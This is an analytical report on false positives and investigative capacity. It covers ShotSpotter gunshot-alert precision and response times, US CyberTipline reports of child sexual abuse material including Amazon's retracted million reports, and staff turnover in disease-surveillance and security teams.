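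The precision of the June alerts was between 13%, if no unconfirmed alert was real, and 95%, if all of them were. Each side of the debate tends to quote a number near one end of this range. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) quotes Brad Lander, then the comptroller, as saying that "false positives" sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time, but the audit had shown only 5% of the alerts to be false. SoundThinking has advertised an accuracy of 97%, but Topper and Ferrazares note that nobody has independently tested this figure. New York's precision could be near 97% only if almost every unconfirmed alert were real gunfire.

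### What the contract rewards

New York's contract sets a performance target of 90%, which the police calculate as

performance = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

This score counts every alert as a success whether or not anyone fired a gun, so it is not a measure of sensitivity, although it looks like one. In June 2022 the company sent 133 alerts for Manhattan, missed 16 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 86%. If it had sent another 56 alerts that month, all caused by fireworks, its score would have risen to 90% without it detecting any more shootings.

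A fairer measure would compare the confirmed shootings that the system detected with those it missed. The auditors found that officers confirmed 20% of the city's alerts in July 2022. If officers confirmed the same share in Manhattan in June, the system detected about 27 confirmed shootings and missed 21, a sensitivity of about 56%. However, the company performed worst in Manhattan, and it met the target in the other four boroughs that year.

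When the company falls short in a borough for two months of a quarter, it owes the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough, but it owes nothing for false alerts. A reviewer who is unsure about a sound therefore has a reason to pass it on, since dismissing a real shooting hurts the company's score, while reporting a firecracker improves it and wastes only police time. In a 2025 statement, the comptroller called this a significant incentive to over-report. The auditors did not test whether reviewers respond to it.

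The police have good reason to avoid missing shootings, since a victim may need urgent help. But the best alert threshold also depends on what officers would otherwise be doing, which the contract doesn't account for. The city could charge the company for false alerts, the way many cities fine the owners of faulty burglar alarms. It would first have to decide how to treat the 82% of alerts that nobody could confirm, because charging for all of them would penalise the company for correctly detecting gunfire that left no evidence.

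The comptroller's auditors recommended that the police evaluate the system more thoroughly before renewing the contract. The police replied that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public. They have since chosen to renew the contract for three years at a cost of about $21.8 million, according to The Conversation (2026).

### Faster responses to gunfire

ShotSpotter's main purpose is to get officers to shootings quickly, and there is fairly consistent evidence that it does. In New York in June 2023, officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots fired outdoors. The advantage is probably larger than 98 seconds, because people may wait before calling. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 shootings that officers confirmed that month.

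In Kansas City, Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Gunshot Detection Technology Time Savings and Spatial Precision*, that alerts arrived earlier and gave a better location than 911 calls about gunfire, though the size of the advantage depended on the circumstances. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* reports that alerts there arrived 93 seconds earlier on average.

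*The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, used location data from patrol cars. When Kansas City officers responded to reports of shots fired, they stopped about 36 metres from the reported spot after an alert and 55 metres after a 911 call. Once within 500 metres, they also reached the spot about two minutes sooner after an alert than after a 911 call. For shootings with non-fatal injuries, however, they took 45 seconds longer after an alert. In Chicago, officers responding to shots fired were only ten seconds faster after an alert.

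Police in Kansas City collected about 30% more ballistic evidence in the area with sensors than in similar areas without them, which could help solve later crimes. But *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, a research summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, reports no reduction in shootings in Chicago and no increase in the share of gun crimes that police solved there.

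Police using gunshot detection can respond faster to gunfire but slower to other calls, because officers are unavailable while they search for casings. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many of the additional alerts involve someone who needs help. In a trial in Durham, North Carolina, ShotSpotter more than doubled the number of gunshot reports, and the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes. But the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* reports that people called 911 about 50 of the 52 serious incidents, while ShotSpotter issued alerts for only 26. Most of the additional alerts were therefore for less serious incidents or for something other than gunfire.

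Supporters often cite an estimate that people report only about 12% of gunfire to 911. The estimate comes from comparing 911 calls with ShotSpotter's own detections in Washington and Oakland. If some of those detections were fireworks, the true share is higher.

The most important possible benefit is faster treatment for gunshot victims. SoundThinking cites an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab that ShotSpotter may save about 85 lives a year in Chicago. The Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without the system. After it went live, the share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower on the side that had it. Applied to 2,124 shootings in 2023, that gives 85 lives. If this is right, it could easily outweigh a minute's delay to other calls. But the researchers gave it only about a three-in-four chance and published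 it in a newspaper opinion article. *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023), an early version of the Chicago response-time study, offers slight support. It found 6% fewer gun-related 911 calls with an injured victim, though chance could explain the result.

### Detroit

Studies in Detroit have not found the delays seen in Chicago. In *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues compared areas that got ShotSpotter in March 2021 with areas that got it in October 2022. Gunshot-related calls for police rose by 322% in the first group, yet police travel times did not change significantly. Violent crime fell by 6.5% and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%, though the evidence for both changes was weak.

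This does not directly contradict the Chicago result, because more than half of Chicago's delay came from waiting for a free officer, which travel time does not include. Detroit also had 10% fewer top-priority calls unrelated to gunshots after installation, which would have left officers more time for alerts.

The second study, by Wong and Ramjee, also found no difference in response times. As Wong told The Conversation, police recovered a gun after 798 of the first 5,853 alerts (14%) but made arrests after only two. Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, credits the system with helping to solve cases and has given totals of both 78 and 256 arrests for 2025. Wong notes that the later figures cover a larger area, so both could be correct, and does not think arrests are a good measure of the system's success. The study also found that 911 calls about gunshots fell by 47% at first and recovered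 after about a year. People may have stopped calling because they assumed the sensors would alert police.

### After Chicago switched the sensors off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024. If alerts had been delaying responses to other calls, those responses should then have sped up most in the areas that lost the sensors. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* (2026) compared the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. Responses to top-priority calls other than gunshots became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere.

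SoundThinking objected that this compares summer with winter. The company used the project's own monthly figures to show that responses were slower in areas with sensors than in the rest of the city in late spring and early summer, and faster in winter. The difference was close to zero in the month of the shutdown and became large only in December. Comparing different seasons is a serious problem because violence and police workloads rise in summer, and probably rise more in the areas that had sensors. The company also pointed out that response times improved by about two minutes in areas that never had sensors, so at most about 2.2 of the 4.2 minutes could be due to the shutdown.

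The UChicago Justice Project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, which largely removes seasonal effects. Response times fell by 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about 76 seconds is close to the 103-second delay that Topper and Ferrazares found when the system was introduced. SoundThinking predicted in its reply that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but did not address these figures.

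The company also complained that the analysis left out gunshot calls, which ShotSpotter was built to speed up. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the effect on other work, but then the analysis cannot show whether the city as a whole is better off. The company also argued that the areas without sensors are quieter and so make a poor comparison. The Chicago rollout study had the same problem, but it tested whether the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The UChicago project reported no such test, nor any measure of statistical uncertainty.

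Falling crime may also explain the faster responses. Between the two nine-month periods, violent crime fell by about 11% and homicides by 32% in the areas that had lost their sensors. Officers there probably had fewer emergencies and would have responded faster even if the sensors had stayed on.

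## Reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States

When their software finds suspected child sexual abuse material, American technology companies often report it without anyone having looked at it, unlike the sensor company in Chicago, where an employee examined each suspicious sound before the police heard about it. The companies' reports pass through a national clearing house to police units that cannot fully investigate them all. Amazon sent more than a million in 2025, and 99.6% were false. Even so, those reports probably took up less police time than true reports that lacked essential details or described something minor.

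### From a platform to a criminal case

US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but not to search for it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a mostly government-funded nonprofit, has run since 1998. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, also requires platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 21.3 million reports arrived that year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

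*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) traces what happens to these reports next. The Stanford researchers interviewed 66 people, including 15 current or former platform employees, eight NCMEC staff and eight people who had worked in US law enforcement. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Nearly all the American officers who agreed to talk specialized in crimes against children, so the study may understate how difficult these reports are for other officers.

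NCMEC first works out where the user is, often from an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, 9% concerned users inside it, and the rest had no known origin. NCMEC forwards most foreign reports automatically. It sends American reports to a federal agency or to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces. If the picture belongs to a series that NCMEC already knows, the report may reach the police within minutes. Other reports wait for an analyst and usually arrive within a few days.

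A task force officer then reads the report and decides whether it describes a crime and who has jurisdiction, which can take several subpoenas. The task force investigates the case itself, passes it to a local police department with trained detectives, or takes no further action. To build a case, officers use a subpoena to get the account holder's name and address and a warrant to get the contents of the account. They then search the suspect's home and devices, and must show who was using the device at the time of the crime.

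One task force detective may be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, or about nine every working day, and a single full investigation can take months. An officer the researchers interviewed was unsure whether more detectives would solve this, because each case also needs people to carry out searches, examine devices and interview witnesses. Phetmanee's point about the slowest stage applies here too.

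### How software recognises an image

Most platforms that search for abuse material look for copies of already identified pictures. Software computes a code, called a hash, from each uploaded picture and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. With a cryptographic hash, any change to the file produces a different code, so a match is almost certain to be right, but resizing the picture is enough to avoid one.

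Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, give similar pictures similar codes, so a platform can recognise a copy that someone has compressed or altered. The platform sets how similar two codes must be to count as a match, and a loose threshold also matches innocent pictures that happen to have similar codes.

New images are not on any list of hashes, so some platforms also use classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to recognise a type of content. Once a person has confirmed that a classifier flagged an image correctly, the platform can add the image's hash to a list.

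The hash lists depend on human checking too. NCMEC's analysts view a file at least three times before they share its hash with companies. Some officers and others told Grossman and colleagues that certain lists contain legal pictures, so even an exact match may not be evidence of a crime.

Switching on such a system can overwhelm a company immediately. An employee of a nonprofit group said one platform ran PhotoDNA for 90 minutes and got enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its small team of moderators for eight months.

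### Amazon's million reports

Amazon scans material from the public web before using it to train AI models. Amazon (2026) told Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that these scans flagged 1,098,047 items as possible abuse material in 2025. The company removed the items from its training data and reported them to NCMEC through an account called Amazon AI Services. People at Amazon reviewed the items only after the company had reported them. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports as false positives.

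The precision of these reports was therefore 4,376 divided by 1,098,047, or 0.40%, about one correct report in 251. The software could have been accurate by most standards and still produced this result. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says it scanned "billions of pieces" of public content. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless item in 1,800, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.05%. But it found at most about two real abuse images or videos per million items, compared with 20 records of an attack per million in Axelsson's example.

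Amazon deliberately chose a loose threshold. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it used "an over-inclusive threshold" and that many of the resulting matches were therefore false. Such a threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because discarding a million harmless files out of billions does little damage, while keeping an abuse image could do serious harm. It makes much less sense for reporting, because someone else has to check each false positive. Amazon could have removed every file the scan flagged and reported only those a person had confirmed.

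Amazon could have afforded such a check. At ten seconds an item, one person could review 1.1 million items in about 3,050 hours, less than two years of full-time work. Videos would take longer, but Amazon has since reviewed all these items. Its picture storage service, Amazon Photos, already had people verify hash matches, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025.

The reports were also unactionable because they named no suspect or location. According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, NCMEC told one of the Stanford researchers in January 2026 that the reports did not include the file or its hash either. The 4,376 true reports were therefore as useless to the police as the false ones. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the account in 2024, and that data from third parties lacked the information an actionable report needs.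 However, the company later supplied web addresses for the confirmed material where it had them, so some useful information was available.

Because Amazon's reports lacked locations, NCMEC could not tell which task force should receive them, so probably few local officers spent time on them. If Amazon had attached an address to every report without improving precision, officers might have had a million false leads to follow.

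Amazon's reports misled the public about the number of AI-generated abuse images. The company had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on its reports, and in July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that such images were flooding the internet. The newspaper cited 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, of which 380,000 came from Amazon. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. The company had been searching its training data for known photographs and videos.

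Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon, which could have explained its reports in a few sentences, and NCMEC, which controls the form and had known for about a year that companies used the box to mean different things. Amazon's reports rose from 84 a day in 2024 to about 3,000 a day in 2025, yet NCMEC said it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. In 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, of which about 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

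### Files that nobody opened

When a company does include the file but nobody there has opened it, American police may need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so the police normally need a warrant to open someone's private files. The amendment does not bind private companies. If a company employee has already opened a file, the police may repeat that search without a warrant, but they may not go further than the employee did.

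Two court decisions made it important whether anyone at the platform had opened a reported file. In *Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC counts as part of the government, or at least as its agent, and should not have opened a user's email without a warrant. In *Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled that investigators needed a warrant to open reported files that no one at the platform had opened, even though the files' hashes matched known material. Two other appeals courts have ruled that investigators don't need a warrant after such a match if an employee had already viewed the original image. Many officers now get a warrant wherever they work, because a judge can exclude evidence from an unlawful search.

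After *Ackerman*, NCMEC stopped opening files meant for American police unless the platform had viewed them or they were public. The reporting form has a box labelled "File Viewed by Company" where platforms can indicate that they viewed a file. NCMEC gave the Stanford researchers figures for the actionable reports it sent to task forces in 2023 that contained at least one file.

| Files marked as viewed by the platform or publicly available | Reports | Share |
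|---|---|---|
| All | 304,435 | 51.4% |
| Some | 50,031 | 8.5% |
| None | 237,451 | 40.1% |
| Total | 591,917 | 100% |

These figures show what platforms marked on the form, which does not always match what they did. Some moderators stop watching a video as soon as they see abuse, to protect themselves. One platform then leaves the box empty because the form asks whether someone viewed the entire file. Other platforms tick the box when an employee viewed a matching image years ago, even though nobody has opened the new copy. Officers know this, and some federal investigators get a warrant even when the box is ticked.

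The legal rule can turn a few seconds of work at a platform into hours of work for the police. Suppose each of the 237,451 unviewed reports contained one picture. At ten seconds each, platform staff could have viewed them all in about 660 hours. If officers spent an hour on a warrant application for each report, they would need 237,451 hours, or a year's work for about 130 people. Some task forces reduce this work by asking a judge for a single warrant that covers hundreds of unrelated reports, but these applications still take time and some judges are reluctant to grant them.

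None of the people interviewed knew of a judge refusing a warrant to open a reported file. If judges approve nearly every application, the warrant stage delays reports without filtering out false ones. An officer may get the warrant, open the file and find a widely shared joke image. The delay can also lead to lost evidence. At the time of the study, the law required platforms to keep reported material for only 90 days, and that period could end before a local officer had a warrant for the rest of the account.

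### Why platforms don't look at everything

Platforms have some good reasons for not opening every file. The work can traumatise moderators, and experienced ones may burn out and leave. Moderators who open files may also have to testify in court, sometimes years later. An employee of one platform that does not review everything described each viewing as a separate harm to the child, and said that reviewing every image every time would be impossible at the platform's scale.

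Some companies can review every report before sending it, even at a large scale. Grossman and colleagues interviewed staff at one larger and one medium-sized platform that do this, partly to avoid sending NCMEC "junk". A company with too many matches to review them all could still check a random sample. If Amazon had checked 100 of its matches, it would probably have found no abuse material, and at most one or two real cases. That would have revealed the problem before it had sent a million reports.

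The concern about trauma is more serious, and reviewing everything would not remove it. If moderators don't look at an image, an officer may have to, and a former defence lawyer argued that this burden belongs with the people who enforce the law. That argument applies mainly to reports that are likely to be true. In Amazon's case, a reviewer would have seen about 250 false matches for each real one, and checking the false matches would mainly have taken time.

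Platforms also argue that they gain nothing by opening a picture that people have already identified. This is convincing if the match is exact and the list is reliable, but it does not justify skipping the check after a loose match. Amazon was also looking for known images, and 99.6% of its matches were something else.

NCMEC has a partial solution for known images. Its staff are labelling the files it has received since 1998, and had finished more than 77 million by the end of 2025. When a new report contains an unopened file with the same hash as a labelled one, NCMEC plans to direct officers to the earlier copy, which they can view without a new warrant and without anyone at the platform having to look again. The plan won't help with new images, which are often the most urgent because the abuse may still be going on.

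### The incentive to over-report

Suppose a moderator finds an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who looks 17. Reporting it has almost no downside for the platform. But if the platform doesn't report a similar picture of someone who really is 17, it may break the law, and one employee mentioned a possible $300,000 fine and public anger. New York's ShotSpotter contract creates a similar imbalance.

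NCMEC has little power to correct this. The law requires it to make every report available to the police, including those it knows nobody will investigate. It also avoids giving platforms written advice on what makes a useful report. If the government or its agent told a company what to search for, defence lawyers could argue that the company was searching on the government's behalf without a warrant. NCMEC therefore explains the form in introductory calls, and a platform can lose that knowledge when the employee who took the call leaves.

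One platform had been automatically submitting files that its AI tool wrongly identified as abuse material. NCMEC emailed the company about the problem, but so politely that staff didn't realize how serious it was. They investigated only after learning that NCMEC would include the company in a public list of those sending unactionable reports. Another platform was included in the same list although it had sent only one or two reports in total. NCMEC has since limited the list to companies with at least 100 reports.

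Penalties for false reports would discourage careless automation, but they could also discourage companies from searching for abuse material. A company that doesn't look for it has little to report and risks few false positives. In 2023 Apple submitted 267 reports and Telegram submitted none, while Facebook submitted 17.8 million. Those figures reflect how hard each company looked more than how much abuse material was on its services. A penalty for each false report would therefore fall most heavily on the companies that search most.

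### How officers choose what to investigate

The Stanford researchers concluded that volume was only part of the problem, because officers often cannot tell from the reports which to investigate first. Two reports may each describe a person who uploaded one known image, but investigating one may turn up nothing more, while investigating the other leads to somebody who is abusing a child. In one case, a report about a single uploaded image led to five arrests, including that of a person who was selling their own son for abuse.

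Officers choose which reports to pursue using whatever clues they can find, which one interviewee compared to holding up a finger to feel the wind. Many give priority to people whose names they recognise, such as registered sex offenders, or to people in positions of trust, such as teachers. Another interviewee objected that this neglects offenders the police don't yet know about.

A better clue is whether the IP address in a report has also appeared on file-sharing networks where people exchange abuse material. NCMEC commissioned software to check this. If two reports each describe a single upload and only one address has appeared on those networks, an officer would have a reason to investigate that report first. Developers finished the software in 2020, but NCMEC still had not connected it to the CyberTipline when the researchers published their study in 2024.

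Part of the reason was a shortage of technical staff. NCMEC pays nonprofit salaries, and technology companies often hire its employees away, including the analysts who know the material best. Police units lose expertise too, as some officers find the work unbearable and others have to rotate through different jobs to advance their careers. (Investigators in other fields also leave because of the work.)

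Memes are a common source of low-priority reports. Some joke images technically meet the legal definition of abuse material, and people also share genuine abuse images in outrage, hoping to get someone caught. Officers rarely need to act on either kind of report. A platform can tick a "Potential Meme" box so that NCMEC labels the report "informational", which most American officers take to mean that they don't have to act on it. If the platform doesn't tick the box, a task force may have to fill in several fields to close the report. This takes a few minutes per report, and some task forces receive hundreds of these reports.

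Investigators also receive duplicate reports. If someone tries to upload the same file 60 times, a platform may send 60 reports. Belgium's federal police received more than 500 reports about a single offender within five months. If an offender disguises their location, these reports can go to several police forces, each unaware that the others have received them. NCMEC links reports that share an email address or another identifier, but at the time of the study its software recognised only exact matches, so it could miss a new account with one changed digit.

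Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, but a repeated file is not necessarily a duplicate report. If a hundred people share one video, the police have a hundred possible suspects.

Officers also disagreed about how many reports were unactionable. One local officer called 90% of them "garbage", even though a task force had already chosen which ones to send. An officer in a well-funded department said very few were truly unactionable. A detective working alone may be unable to pursue a report that names an account but gives no address, while a department with staff to write subpoenas may handle it routinely. The share of unactionable reports therefore depends partly on who receives them.

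### The dispute over report quality in 2026

On 16 March 2026 NCMEC sent Senator Grassley a letter criticising eight companies that had together submitted 81% of the previous year's reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises the letter's complaints, which concern several problems that need different fixes.

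| Problem | Examples from 2025 | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| False | Amazon's retracted reports; TikTok's reports of adults and clothed children; Discord's reports of gore | A human check or a stricter threshold |
| Unactionable | 96% of Grindr's 111,000 reports had no location; over 90% of X.AI's 135,000 lacked enough user information at first | Adding the missing details, even afterwards |
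| Duplicate | About 3,900 reports from one technical fault at Meta | Merging reports |
| Low priority | Memes; sexual messages with no sign of greater danger | A label that lets officers leave them until later |

Companies can fix an unactionable report, unlike a false one, by resubmitting it with more information. X.AI resubmitted all its past reports with more information about users, including their locations. Grindr resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised to resubmit another 54,000.

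Police feedback gives some idea of the burden. According to The Washington Times (2026), NCMEC found that investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they lacked the information to open a case. Officers said they could not act on more than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which they gave feedback. But officers rarely send feedback, and they may be more likely to do so when a report has annoyed them, so the true share for Snapchat could be much lower.

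Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, submitted nearly 11 million reports in 2025, more than half the total. NCMEC complained about duplicates, violent content unrelated to children, and poor information in nearly 1.2 million reports of online enticement and sex trafficking. Meta (2026) replied on 19 May that it was disappointed by the letter. It accepted several of the faults but said it had already fixed them. The violent content, for example, came from an error in how its system bundled files, and Meta introduced a first fix in December 2025.

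NCMEC and Meta also gave different accounts of a problem with reports that relied on Meta's age classifier. The classifier uses a person's profile, activity and contacts to predict when a user who claims to be an adult is really a child. NCMEC said it produced false positives. Meta said officers had complained instead that its reports didn't explain why it thought the user was a child, so they could not persuade a judge to let them request the account records. Both complaints may be justified, but if officers never identified the user, the report is unconfirmed rather than false.

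Meta also blamed NCMEC for part of the load on the police. In September 2025 the two organisations introduced a category for sexual messages to children that showed no sign of more serious danger. NCMEC was supposed to label these reports informational and keep them out of the task forces' main queues. Meta said it discovered in January 2026 that an error in NCMEC's code was sending them to the task forces anyway. Meta reported that fixing the error cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached task forces by about 45%.

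If that figure is right, task forces had been receiving about 80% more of these reports than they should have. The extra reports were low-priority cases sent to the wrong place, though they weren't false and may have been actionable. Correcting the code removed them without any change to Meta's detectors. Meta had an obvious interest in shifting blame, and it didn't specify whether the 45% covered only its own reports or those from all companies.

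An earlier change also greatly reduced the number of reports. Souras, speaking for NCMEC, testified to a House committee that since March 2024 large platforms have been able to bundle reports about the same viral image. Meta was the only company using the feature, and the CyberTipline's total fell from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. A bundle still lists every user and incident, so the drop is not evidence that people shared less abuse material. Discord has since begun combining its reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

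By August 2026 NCMEC was much more positive. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), it wrote that all eight companies had engaged constructively to "significantly improve" their reporting. Amazon now has people confirm matches from the public web before it reports them, and its reports include the files and their web addresses. TikTok, which had earlier told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities, now sends far fewer reports of irrelevant content.

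Grassley's office credits the improvements to his inquiry, which began in April, but some came earlier. NCMEC noticed better reports from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in the first months of the year, and Meta's repairs to its handling of violent content date from 2025. Press coverage of Amazon in January may also have helped. The committee's summary lists what each company changed but gives no new figures for precision or for the share of reports that police could use. Some of the faults also affected few reports, such as the 3,900 duplicates that Meta traced to a technical fault, which were less than 0.04% of its total.

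### Cases that police do not reach

Nobody knows how many children the police failed to help because officers were busy with poor reports. The records of uninvestigated reports do not show what an investigation would have found, and the same is true of unchecked alerts in hospitals and security centres. The 2026 letters also came from interested parties, since the companies were defending their reputations and NCMEC wanted better reports.

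The available figures give only a lower limit. Grossman and colleagues found estimates that 5% to 7.6% of reports to task forces lead to an arrest. One task force officer estimated that 3.8% of the reports in their state in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child whom someone was blackmailing with sexual images. Investigating a random sample of the reports that officers set aside could help show how many more such children there were, but each case takes months, so officers would have to postpone reports that looked more urgent.

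Delay has caused harm in at least one documented case. A task force received a report from NCMEC about a foster parent who was abusing children, and city police arrested a suspect six months later. Neither agency told child protection services in the meantime, although state law required them to. The resulting lawsuit against the two police agencies and the state was settled for $10.5 million.

That settlement has made some police departments reluctant to accept reports. Departments that work with a task force may fear being sued over a report they didn't reach in time, and a few have withdrawn. Their reports go back to the task force, which then has more to investigate with the same staff. Even so, the number of participating departments has grown since 2016.

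## Interviews and surveys on staffing and turnover

A team's capacity depends on how many investigators it has and what they know. In interviews and surveys, staff in public health and computer security describe high turnover, little training and tedious work, and some say colleagues left because of false positives. These accounts are good evidence of how teams lose capacity, but weaker evidence of why people leave.

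### Why headcount overstates capacity

Suppose ten of the payment company's 142 investigators leave and ten trainees replace them on the same day. An experienced investigator checks 36 alerts a day. A trainee checks 18 and takes up two hours of an experienced colleague's six-hour day, so that colleague checks 12 fewer. Each trainee adds only six checks a day overall. The team's capacity drops from 5,112 alerts a day to 4,812, below the 5,095 that arrive. If training lasts 60 working days, the backlog reaches about 17,000 alerts. Once everyone is trained, the team can check only 17 more alerts a day than arrive, so it would need about 1,000 working days to clear the backlog.

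Shift work leaves even fewer people on duty at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, sickness and training take up 15% of their time, it takes nearly five. A team of nine, the size of the Illinois computing centre's, could keep fewer than two seats filled around the clock.

New investigators also lack local knowledge, even when their general training is good. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about being surprised when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because its staff worked a different week. Another team investigated a large flow of data from a customer to an outside company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company. Some analysts need a government security clearance, which makes recruiting harder, and even those with clearance may not be allowed to see a customer's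 network diagrams.

*A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* reports that security staff pass on their working knowledge to one another without writing it down. When experienced people leave, they can take this knowledge with them, and a newcomer who arrives later may have to learn it by investigating the same harmless events again.

### How health officials verify an outbreak alert

Verifying a single alert from Indonesia's disease early-warning system can take many people. Every week, staff at local health centres use text messages or a website to report how many patients have each of 23 diseases or groups of symptoms. The software raises an alert when cases increase enough to suggest an outbreak.

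Officials then check whether the alert is correct, since a mistyped number could also trigger one. If it is correct, they assess whether the cases amount to an outbreak. If there are signs of one, a team visits the area, looks for more cases and takes samples for laboratory testing. The health ministry and its provincial and district offices coordinate this work across more than 10,000 health centres.

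An alert can stall because a health centre has no trained officer, nobody can travel to the area, or the laboratory is busy. Hiring more people at the district office would solve none of these problems.

### Turnover in outbreak surveillance

Hardhantyo, Djasri and colleagues (2022), in *Quality of National Disease Surveillance Reporting before and during COVID-19*, held focus groups with 38 Indonesian health officials and interviewed five other people who knew the system well. Participants said that surveillance officers at health centres changed jobs more often than other staff. Handovers were inconsistent, and new officers lacked training. Some officers had no background in surveillance and struggled with the definitions of the diseases they had to report. Because of staff shortages, many also had other duties.

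Reporting nevertheless improved until the pandemic. The share of districts that met the government's standard of sending at least 90% of expected reports rose from 55% in 2017 to 75% in 2019, then fell to 53% in 2020. The share that sent at least 90% of reports on time fell from 75% to 34%. Turnover is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. Participants said managers had moved surveillance staff to COVID-19 work, so these officers were no longer available for routine surveillance, although they had not left their employer.

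*Optimizing surveillance post-pandemic* (Lofgren, Donadel and colleagues, 2025) evaluated six systems for tracking COVID-19 and other respiratory viruses in the Philippines. In April 2023, the team visited 26 sites in three of the country's 17 regions, including public health offices, hospitals and health centres. Staff reported heavy workloads, high turnover, too little training and unclear job descriptions. The health department had hired many surveillance officers on short-term contracts during the pandemic, and staff doubted that they could keep up with the work once those contracts ended. They also had to use eight poorly connected information systems, which duplicated some of their work.

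The Philippine records fit the staff's account that COVID-19 took priority. The median time from a patient's first symptoms until the laboratory result was reported back was three days for COVID-19 and 20 days for severe respiratory infections at selected hospitals. The two systems worked differently, so staffing may explain only part of this gap. The evaluation did not measure how many people left or how much this slowed the work.

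*Understanding mSOS* (Toda, Njeru and colleagues, 2017) studied a pilot in Kenya in which health workers sent a coded text message when they suspected one of 12 serious diseases or events, such as cholera or measles. The alerts did not come from software, but officials still had to follow them up. The researchers interviewed 32 heads of rural health facilities, most of them nurses, and 11 local surveillance coordinators. Staff transfers were common, often with no proper handover. Some facilities had only one nurse, and if that nurse had been trained to use the system and then moved, there might be nobody left who knew how to send an alert.

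Having trained staff did not guarantee a response either. Ten of the 11 coordinators said they lacked transport or money for field visits, and some paid for motorcycle repairs themselves. One facility head had reported a baby with suspected tetanus, who died before anyone came. Another said the text messages had made reporting faster but had not changed the response.

*Comprehensive Vaccine-Preventable Disease Surveillance in the Western Pacific Region* (Donadel, Scobie and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 87 publications and reports, which described high turnover among surveillance staff as a major problem in Cambodia, Laos, Mongolia, the Pacific islands, the Philippines and Vietnam. Health departments had to keep repeating basic training, and local offices in Laos and the Pacific islands had limited capacity to verify and investigate alerts.

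These evaluations provide little evidence of how much verification is lost when staff leave. The Indonesian figures count reports sent in, and the Philippine figures measure how quickly results moved through the system. To measure the loss, researchers would need to count how many alerts arrived, how many were verified within the target time and how many proved real, then compare periods of higher and lower turnover.

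### South Korea's mixed evidence

A surveillance system can apparently keep working despite extreme turnover if its staff have a simple enough job. *The Hand, Foot, and Mouth Disease Sentinel Surveillance System in South Korea* (Kim, Achangwa and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a network of about 100 children's clinics that report cases of this common childhood infection. In 2022, turnover among the national agency's surveillance officers was 260%, which means they stayed less than five months on average. The agency offered them no regular training.

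Yet 93% of the expected clinic reports arrived that year, and the agency published results about a week after receiving them. Monthly case numbers also closely followed those in national insurance records. Reporting had been worse in 2020 and 2021, but turnover figures for those years are not available.

The clinics did most of the work in this system, and software automatically prompted them for missing information. The officers therefore needed less local knowledge than someone investigating a possible outbreak. Kim and colleagues also did not test what share of reported cases were real, so the results show that information kept coming in, but they don't show whether verification remained good.

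South Korea's field epidemiologists are doctors who investigate outbreaks for provincial and city governments. They are on call around the clock and often have little supervision. Ryu (2020), in *Turnover Intention among Field Epidemiologists in South Korea*, surveyed all 23 who were working in October 2018, and 17 replied. Nine of the 17 (53%) planned to leave before the end of their term.

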